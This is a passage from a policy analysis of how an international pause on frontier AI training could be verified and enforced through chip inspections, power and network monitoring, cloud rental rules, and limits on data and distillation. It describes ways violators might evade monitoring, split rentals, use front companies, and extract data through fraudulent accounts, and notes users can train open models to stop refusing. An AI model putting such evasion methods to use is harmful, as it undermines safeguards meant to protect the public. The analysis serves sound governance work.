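Even a correct count of the chips would not show what they are computing. To monitor that, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the approach in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, under which inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites. Tamper-proof cameras and measuring devices would support the inspectors.

Power use can reveal training because the chips alternate between computing together and exchanging results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that tracks this cycle in the power use of a whole data centre, even as it speeds up or slows down. The program needs only a meter that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes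 of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

Of the eight hiding methods tested, the best escaped detection in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of hidden runs. In small experiments, hidden training also took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. On 10,000 H100s, a run to 10^24 FLOP would then last roughly 6 to 11 days instead of 3, which gives inspectors more time to notice it.

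The results are promising, but the power data came from a simulation, not a real data centre. The program also works by detecting a regular cycle in power use, so it would flag work other than training that has a similar cycle.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current of a single Nvidia H200 during permitted work and built a detector to flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier detectors had instead learned from examples of forbidden training and did badly against some disguises they had not seen, in one case catching only 43%.

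One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if the rate held, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and respond only when many chips raised one together, which should happen during a large training run. The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors made that recording, the detector could later miss training without any sign of failure.

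Network traffic gives inspectors a second source of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips for inspectors to see all the traffic between them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a cluster connects to the outside world, which avoids that redesign.

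Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. Such a group can still generate text, but it cannot usefully join a larger training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to anyone's code. This would work well for the loosest cap, which 128 H100s would need about 620 years to reach by themselves. They could reach the strictest cap in about seven and a half months, so enforcing that cap would also require other checks.

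### Re-running declared work

Inspectors can also test whether a declared training run happened as described. Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for this in 2023. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and records the data used between them. Inspectors later choose an interval at random, start from the weights saved at its beginning, and run the same code on the same data. If the declaration is true, the resulting weights should be very close to the next saved copy.

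Inspectors do not have to repeat the whole training run. If a developer had falsified 10% of the stretches of the run, and inspectors re-ran 30 chosen at random, the chance that at least one was false would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false stretch. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer might be able to produce convincing records of training that never took place, and that inspectors would need further tests to rule this out.

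Re-running also cannot detect work that the developer left out of the declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore combine it with compute accounting. Inspectors estimate a site's total computing, for example from its power use, and subtract the declared work. The remainder is required to be too small for a violation.

How well this works depends on how much computing inspectors fail to account for. Suppose they could account for 95% of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s. The missing 5% would equal 5,000 H100s running full time, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in 6 days and 10^25 in two months, but would need 16 years for 10^27. Baker and colleagues say that measurements from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing. Their methods are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Since 3,000 H100s perform about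 10^25 FLOP in three months, Baker and colleagues do not claim that these methods could enforce a cap of 10^24.

### Checks built into the chip

The chip itself has the most complete record of what it computes. Baker and colleagues describe two existing security features that could make this record available to inspectors. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. With both, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a particular model.

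But these features were not built to withstand a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of such technology. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They think that confidential computing on today's leading chips could cover an important part of the world's stock fairly soon, though they want more research on how well it resists very sophisticated attacks. Baker and colleagues think existing features are unlikely to be secure enough. Their doubts seem more persuasive for an agreement between the United States and China. Each side would have to trust chips that its rival had designed or could tamper with, and nobody can check the whole structure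 of a finished chip without destroying it. The same features could be quite useful against a private company acting without a government's help.

An alternative is to add a separate secure processor next to each existing chip. It could save copies of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, and an enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. A more ambitious proposal would let a large training run start only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no prototype of this and no settled answer to what should happen if one party stops responding.

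### Switching chips off

If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the agreement could require the owner to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the last resort that makes the rest of the system workable. Declared chips are kept together in known buildings, where an operator can cut the power from a single point and inspectors can check continuously that it stays off. This is much easier than working out what a running chip is computing. But a shutdown would also stop all the permitted work, which would make governments less willing to join.

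Shutdown also depends on the host government's cooperation. A government that expelled the inspectors could turn the power back on. Other members would know at once that something was wrong, but how long they had to respond would depend on the cap. With 100,000 H100s, the government could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, before other governments had met. It would need more than nine months to reach 10^27, which is enough time for sanctions or other pressure. To have as long to respond under a strict cap, members would have to dismantle the chips or move them out of the country.

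The methods also differ greatly in how soon they could be ready.

| Method | What inspectors learn | How soon | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors and cameras | which chips are present and whether anyone moves them | at once, if the host gives access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Location checks by reply time | roughly where a chip is | about a year | Avellar and Grunewald |
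| Power meters and network taps | whether the chips' activity fits the declaration | several months at best | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure processor beside each chip | whether the chip's memory fits the declaration | under two years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart |
| Re-running declared work | whether a declared run is genuine | needs more research | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
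| Confidential computing on existing chips | which code and data a chip used | on some leading chips now, with doubtful security | Baker and colleagues |
| New features in future chips | which code and data a chip used | several years | Harack and colleagues |
| Shutdown | that the chips are doing nothing | no new technology needed | Koopmanschap and Barten |

The estimate of several months for power meters and network taps looks optimistic. Harack and colleagues are referring to simple devices with a narrow purpose, and they acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of recording network traffic on a large scale are still unclear. Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring might require a device for every chip, so millions would have to be made and installed. They expect that a determined government could get around most of the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.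 In the meantime, they would rely more on people, including whistleblowers.

### Would governments let inspectors in?

Governments and companies have strong reasons to refuse monitoring. A data centre may hold model weights worth billions of dollars, or run software for the military and intelligence services. Inspectors from a rival country could steal secrets, and a device installed to measure electricity use could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage.

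Some of the information inspectors need is not especially sensitive. The location of a data centre could help an enemy choose targets, but as Baker and colleagues point out, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. A power meter on the cable into a building records nothing about the code running inside. Both sides could agree on a simple public design for the meter, then take random samples apart to check that nobody had added anything. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military sites, so that inspecting the facilities does not expose those sites.

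Re-running declared work is much harder because it requires the model, code and data themselves. Harack and colleagues propose a way to protect them. While the chips work, trusted hardware produces a short digital fingerprint of the code and data, which identifies them without revealing them. The operator later sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints, run the agreed tests and release only the verdict.

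This would answer the objection if both sides trusted the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues list creating one as an open problem, and Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". A government would be putting its most valuable models in a building its main rival helped build. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI system could do some of the auditing there, because operators can erase its memory afterwards, but both sides would then have to trust the AI too.

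Political resistance could therefore stop some methods that work technically. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, but acknowledge that these may become limits before the technology does. The parties could begin with counts, cameras, power meters and slower connections, none of which require access to code. Where those were not enough, they could keep chips switched off. At the strictest cap, they might have to switch off a large share of the world's AI chips until re-running or on-chip checks were ready.

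## Does control of cloud access add anything to control of chips?

Inspectors at a data centre deal with the owner of the chips, but the people training a model there may be customers in another country. This creates both a gap and an opportunity for governments trying to enforce a pause.

Controls on chip sales leave a gap because a company can rent chips it isn't allowed to buy, and renting is cheaper for anyone who needs them only once. Renting an Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If a B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, as the B200 is, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $2 million in rent. Buying the 290 H100s that could do it in 100 days would cost $9 million. A renter also doesn't have to smuggle the chips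 or hide the building that houses them.

The opportunity is that the provider keeps the chips, so it can close the account of a customer who lied about who it was.

### Who rents out AI chips?

Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all of them except Meta run large cloud businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, rent almost all of their compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets most of its capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, while Anthropic relies on Google and Amazon. Ordering these few providers to cut off access could stop both developers almost at once.

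Google and Meta train models on their own chips, so no outside provider can cut them off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes applying the same rules to chips that a company uses itself. But a company checking its own AI division is a much weaker safeguard than one checking a customer, so inspectors would have to do more of the checking.

The 71% figure also overstates how concentrated the market is for someone trying to evade a pause. The other 29% is nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, and non-Chinese buyers own over 4 million of these. Some belong to "neoclouds", newer and mostly smaller firms like CoreWeave. A violator needs only one willing provider, and at the strictest proposed cap that provider needs only about 290 chips. ChinaTalk reports many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for capacity, but nobody outside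 the industry knows how many neoclouds agree.

### What can a provider learn about its customers?

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud providers and studied the privacy policies of several others to find out what data providers already record. A provider's ordinary business data includes most of what it would need to enforce a compute threshold.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it shows | How a customer could get around it |
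|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | yes | who the customer claims to be | a false identity or a front company |
| Number of chips rented, and for how long | yes | the most compute the customer can have used | splitting the work between accounts or providers |
| Power use and traffic between machines | yes | whether the work looks like training | disguising the work, which probably slows it down |
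| Activity inside each machine | some providers do | the same, in more detail | the same |
| Code and data | no | which model the customer is training, and on what | not applicable |

The bill is the most useful of these records because a customer can hardly falsify it. At full speed on 8-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP a day, so nobody can reach the strictest cap, 10^24 FLOP, with fewer than about 5,800 H100-days. At the November price for B300s, that much compute costs around $400,000, and a provider could clear every customer who has spent less on the bill alone. But plenty of ordinary businesses spend more than that, so the provider would still have many customers to examine. Under the loosest cap, 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to around $400 million, and very few customers have bills that size.

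To sort the remaining customers, the provider must identify what kind of job each is running. Heim and colleagues cite a program that used measurements from more than 3,000 jobs to identify, with 95% accuracy, which of ten types of AI model each job involved. They doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre. Researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, and none of the customers was trying to hide anything. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error can lead to a false report to a regulator. Kimpson and colleagues built power-use detectors that are designed to work despite some attempts to disguise a job, and a cloud provider could install them without waiting for a treaty.

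A customer can also divide one training run between several providers. Suppose it rents 290 H100s from one company for 25 days, saves the partly trained model, and continues with a second company, then a third and a fourth. Together the four stages use 10^24 FLOP, but each provider sees only a quarter of that. Money launderers do something similar, called structuring, when they split a large payment to stay under a bank's reporting limit. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also report how fast a customer is computing, which would look the same at all four companies, and that they keep records in a standard form so that someone can combine them.

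Combining the records is only possible if providers know that the four accounts belong to the same customer, which know-your-customer checks are supposed to establish. Heim and colleagues recommend copying the stricter checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners. Such checks are practical for a few dozen customers but not for thousands. In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify their foreign customers, and ChinaTalk was still urging the government to adopt the proposal in 2026. A January 2026 rule applies a narrower version to some chip sales (Federal Register, 2026). The chips' buyer must screen remote users, and the licence application must list any who are based in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries, or who have a parent company there.

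Cloud providers can see very little of a customer's code and data, because cloud services are designed to keep them private and most customers would leave a provider that read them. A provider can therefore enforce a limit on the amount of computing far more easily than a rule about what the computing is for. It could refuse to supply more than a set amount until the customer showed official approval, as Heim and colleagues propose. This would be much safer than waiting for signs of a violation, since a customer with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days.

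### How much compute does China rent?

Until November 2026, American law treated buying and renting AI chips very differently. Exporting them to a company headquartered in China has required a licence since November 2023, even if the chips go to its offices in another country, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. But the bureau concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not put its own Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre could therefore legally rent the same kind of chips from a Malaysian firm.

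Chinese companies rented many chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total, and that these rented chips are the largest part.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
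| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk added up the clusters that Chinese companies are known to use, mainly in Southeast Asia, then scaled up the total using a guess at how many remain undiscovered. The largest unknown is the cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. A second ChinaTalk writer independently worked backwards from what China's AI models would need and also got about 2.8 million, but the ranges are so wide that the match may be partly luck.

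ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centre. This argument is weak because the chips exchange most of their training data with one another within the site, and the customer only has to send instructions and collect results. A reader made much the same objection in a comment on the article and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

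American officials believe that Chinese developers train models abroad. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China's Moonshot AI of using Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, possibly to train its models, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026).

### The American rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States closed most of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials decide applications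 case by case.

Whoever exports the chips or passes them on must get a licence if they have "knowledge" of how the data centre will use them. If a data centre imports chips for European customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator also needs a licence for the change.

A volume counts as significant above 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. For an H100 processing 16-bit numbers, the limit converts as follows:

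989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per H100

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

About 300 of the newer B200s would also reach the limit. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s need 38 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, just over a year for 10^25 and more than a century for 10^27. The limit would therefore be low enough for the loosest caps proposed for a pause but much too high for the strictest. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites total only about 250,000 TPP.

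The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that data centres are linked if they share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. A provider therefore can't get around the limit by splitting one customer's work across linked data centres.

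A customer might still rent just under 760 H100s from each of several unconnected companies. Four such rentals would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 100 days, but reaching 10^27 in that time would take around 380. The customer would have to train one model across the separate sites, which is difficult but getting easier, and it is unclear whether the sites would then count as linked.

Providers that already served such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

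The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show people. The exemption may be hard to police. ByteDance, for example, has an obvious use for recommender systems and also develops large AI models. A provider that cannot read its customers' code would have to rely on their declarations or on differences in how the two kinds of work use the chips.

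### What has the rule done so far?

The rule was less than three weeks old in early December 2026, so the evidence is thin. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. The price of renting a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, and Asian data centres have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. One would expect all of this if Chinese customers were leaving, although rental prices also fall for other reasons.

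In a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, people familiar with Moonshot said the company usually releases a major model every six months but would expect to need a year or more if it lost all its computing abroad. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but a source said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Part of that delay comes from American companies making it harder for Chinese developers to train on the answers of American models.

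These are forecasts from unnamed people, and companies often exaggerate the harm a new regulation will do. If the forecasts are right, losing rented compute would slow a leading Chinese developer to about half its pace. That would be a large setback for a competitor, but a pause agreement requires the forbidden training to stop. By ChinaTalk's figures, China would still have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home, far more than it would need to violate even the loosest cap.

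SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to move their training to China and keep using foreign data centres to run finished models. Running models is easier to divide into small rentals that stay under the limit. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) add that the restrictions give China more reason to speed up its own chip development. Moving training to China would also leave American officials with less oversight of it, because they can press a data centre in Malaysia to open its records but not one in Inner Mongolia.

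### Shell companies and foreign providers

The most obvious way around the rule is to rent through someone else. The rule covers indirect as well as direct access, and suppliers have to check who owns or controls their customers. But a front company can look ordinary, as TSMC found when Huawei bought millions of dies through one. According to The Business Times, The New York Times has reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of Alibaba, which also rented from Megaspeed. With one or two such companies in between, the data centre's owner may not know whose model is training on its chips.

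Renting through a front company is still riskier for the violator than smuggling chips through one, because the deception has to last until training ends rather than just until the chips are delivered. During training, the provider can see where the connections come from and who pays the bills. How much this helps depends on the cap. A run to 10^27 FLOP on 290,000 chips gives investigators 100 days to look into a very large customer, but a run to 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 chips would probably be over before anyone became suspicious.

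Providers outside the United States are a second worry. In early November 2026, Moonshot was reportedly trying to rent Nvidia chips from European neoclouds (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). The new rule also covers these providers, because it applies to American chips anywhere, including those in servers built by foreign companies. Moving from Malaysia to Germany would therefore not help Moonshot if the German provider complied with the rule.

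A provider that disobeys risks fines and the loss of future American chips. This is a strong threat to a company that is still growing, but a weaker one to a company that already has all the chips it wants and does no business in the United States. The bureau's claims about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were lawful may also face legal challenges, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

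The rule may also have a gap inside the United States, because it applies only to exports and transfers abroad. Chinese companies may therefore still be able to rent chips installed in the United States, where the US government could monitor them closely.

### Why cloud control still depends on chips

The November rule shows how closely the two controls are connected. The United States required a licence for the chips rather than banning the sale of computing time itself, and foreign providers comply because they want to keep buying the chips. If Huawei or another Chinese company could supply good chips in large numbers, a provider in Thailand or Brazil could buy those and rent them to whomever it liked. For now Huawei cannot meet demand even in China, so the threat of being cut off works, but it will weaken as Chinese production grows.

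Control of chips depends on control of cloud access to a lesser degree. Without the November rule, export controls left Chinese companies with access to about a million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as they had smuggled, by ChinaTalk's count. A pause agreement that withheld chips from a non-party but ignored rentals would have the same gap. The gap would be larger for a country with no chip industry, which could get nearly all its compute by renting.

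Cloud control can help on its own when both the customer and the provider are in countries that have joined the agreement. Governments there can order the provider to check its customers and report large jobs, without having to threaten its chip supply. This would catch many private groups that could otherwise use a company credit line to rent computing power for a forbidden $2 million training run. It would also cost little, because providers already keep most of the records.

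Members of the agreement would have to either stop renting chips to countries outside it or rent to them under supervision. The United States has mostly chosen to cut China off, which makes sense in a race. For a pause, supervised renting may often be better, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would permit it. A country that rents has fewer chips of its own to hide and less reason to build a chip industry, and members can end its access if it breaks the rules. Once they cut it off, they lose that leverage and can no longer see what it is training. This reasoning applies best to countries that have few chips. China has enough to do forbidden training at home while renting abroad for everything else.

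## Could training data be withheld?

A data supplier can't cut off a developer in the middle of a training run the way a cloud provider can. Once the developer has copied a dataset, the supplier can't take it back and may never learn that the copy exists.

Anyone can collect public text from the internet, but developers also train on other material, including examples that people write for particular uses, rankings of competing answers, and text that AI models generate (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). These come from fewer suppliers, so they are better candidates for a chokepoint.

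### How much text does a forbidden training run need?

Epoch AI's researchers have tried to estimate when developers will run out of public text written by people. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Their 2024 revision forecast that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more text than is efficient. That period has begun and AI models are still improving, partly through substitutes that Villalobos and colleagues had suggested, such as text generated by other models.

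A shortage would mostly affect the leading developers, because only they train on anything close to all the available text. Someone breaking a pause could manage with far less. A standard approximation gives the amount:

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. A common rule of thumb is that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best model by training it on about 20 tokens per weight. The table applies this rule to three of the proposed caps, assuming four bytes per token.

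| Cap (FLOP) | Text needed | Storage | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.8 trillion tokens | 7 terabytes | about 290 |
| 10^25 | 5.8 trillion tokens | 23 terabytes | about 2,900 |
| 10^27 | 58 trillion tokens | 230 terabytes | about 290,000 |

Raising the compute cap a thousandfold means that a training run at the cap needs 1,000 times as many chips but only about 32 times as much text, because much of the extra compute goes into a larger model. At the strictest cap, all the training text fits on one hard disk.

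Much training data is also free. In 2024 the company Hugging Face published FineWeb, a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text that anyone can download. That is enough for a run at either of the lower caps. It could also be enough at the loosest cap, because Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text about four times works almost as well as training on new text. Developers often use several times more text per weight than the rule suggests to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, but a violator could do without that saving.

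### Why closing websites doesn't withhold their text

Many websites have started to refuse crawlers, the programs that collect text for AI companies. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) examined about 14,000 web domains for the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data. It measured the restrictions against C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within one year, website owners closed off about 5% of all the text in C4 to AI crawlers, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Including sites whose terms of service prohibit crawling, the restricted share of C4 is 45%.

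The restrictions have since spread. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

These measures may well raise costs for a company that obeys them, but they do little to limit what a violator can use. The restrictions that Longpre and colleagues measured are either terms of service or requests in a text file, and a crawler can ignore both. They also apply only to future visits. The text in C4 dates from 2019, and every developer who downloaded it still has a copy, which a treaty couldn't recall even if it ordered websites to close.

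Non-public data also leaks. Toner describes a breach in April 2026 at Mercor, a major supplier of training data to American AI companies. Hackers took four terabytes, much of which could probably help train advanced models. Copying that much takes about nine hours over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. One theft of data can supply any number of developers, whereas smuggling chips takes trucks, false paperwork and a buyer for each load.

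Data therefore fails most of the six tests. Inspectors can't easily detect it, suppliers can't reliably keep anyone from getting it, and public text has millions of owners. Inspectors can count it, but the total isn't very informative, because a few thousand well-chosen examples can improve a model more than a billion words of ordinary web text.

### Making new data with compute

A developer who ran short of human text could make more text, for example by having a model rewrite, translate or expand what already exists. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models get worse if each generation learns only from the output of the one before. But a violator would still have all the old human text, and mixing it with the generated text largely avoids the problem.

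The other way is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This requires only a way to recognise a right answer, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem or a set of tests that working code must pass. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this method raised its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition exam from 15.6% to 71.0%, without training on worked solutions written by people.

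Developers still need tens of thousands of tasks, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), but AI can also do much of the work of producing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that researchers at the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.AI) turned public records of software flaws into hacking challenges and used Anthropic's Claude model to write tasks, solutions and tests. The method is weaker in fields where no program can judge the result, such as laboratory work.

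Both methods use compute to make up for missing data. A developer with enough chips can generate more text if it runs short, but it can't train anything without chips, however much text it has. If a treaty could limit only one of the two, chips would be the better choice.

### Distillation

Distillation is a faster way to get good data. A developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller versions. American companies object when competitors distill their models, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict this.

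In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House made a similar accusation in April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

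By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and given totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
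| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two cases show how hard it is to keep a model's answers from a developer. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, and that MiniMax used a shell company to run its own service reselling access to American models. Neither method requires the developer to hold an account in its own name.

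These attributions come from one company, but American agencies have made similar ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese firms on 8 September. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound".

### How much does distillation help?

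An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) reports both views and carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be even the primary factor, and says there isn't enough public information to determine how much it contributes. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the gains as very uneven, but says they can be massive in a field where the developer has no training process of its own.

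ByteDance offers a rough comparison. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is still among China's large AI developers, which suggests that distillation is useful but not essential. But it also rents a great deal of compute abroad, so smaller companies might not manage as well without distillation.

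For a pause, the compute that distillation needs matters as much as the gain. The Reuters review describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They turned these into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. If each example had 2,000 tokens, the training took about 10^19 FLOP. That is a thousandth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring, so inspectors watching for large training runs would not notice it.

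Distillation on Alibaba's alleged scale would be easier to notice. At 2,000 tokens each, 151 million exchanges come to about 300 billion tokens. Training the same 72-billion-weight model on them would take about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the 10^23 that Scher and colleagues would allow for further training of an existing model. The looser proposals would easily permit it.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, mostly helps a developer catch up with the stronger model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it leaves developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If a pause froze the leading models, distillation could help other countries approach their level but would do much less to help them pass it, which would take their own research and compute.

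### Do the defences work?

American companies have tried several defences since February. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it bans accounts it links to distillation. It has trained programs to recognise suspicious requests, and it can make suspicious users prove who they are. Claude also shows only a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full reasoning.

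Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that these measures have cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The two ranges are equivalent, so they may well come from one measurement and shouldn't count as separate evidence. Anthropic also can't measure extraction it fails to detect.

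The side effects so far seem small. EconoTimes reports that some developers had to update their software, and that the safeguards could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

A distiller may still have plenty of data after losing 99% of its exchanges. A 99% cut would reduce Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to 1.5 million, and a 90% cut would leave 15 million, nearly as many as the three companies accused in February had allegedly collected in total. Anthropic's own research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

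Distillers can also move to a different model. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of its best public model, Fable, after safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought those were less well protected. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers turned to Google once Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their defences. As with the transit countries that supplied Russia, one poorly protected supplier can undo much of the others' work. But there are only a few suppliers here, so a government could require all of them to meet the same standard.

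### Leaving dangerous subjects out

Data control has worked better for the narrower purpose of keeping a model from learning about one dangerous subject. The developer removes documents on that subject before training. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can easily train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests but would find it harder to teach it the missing knowledge.

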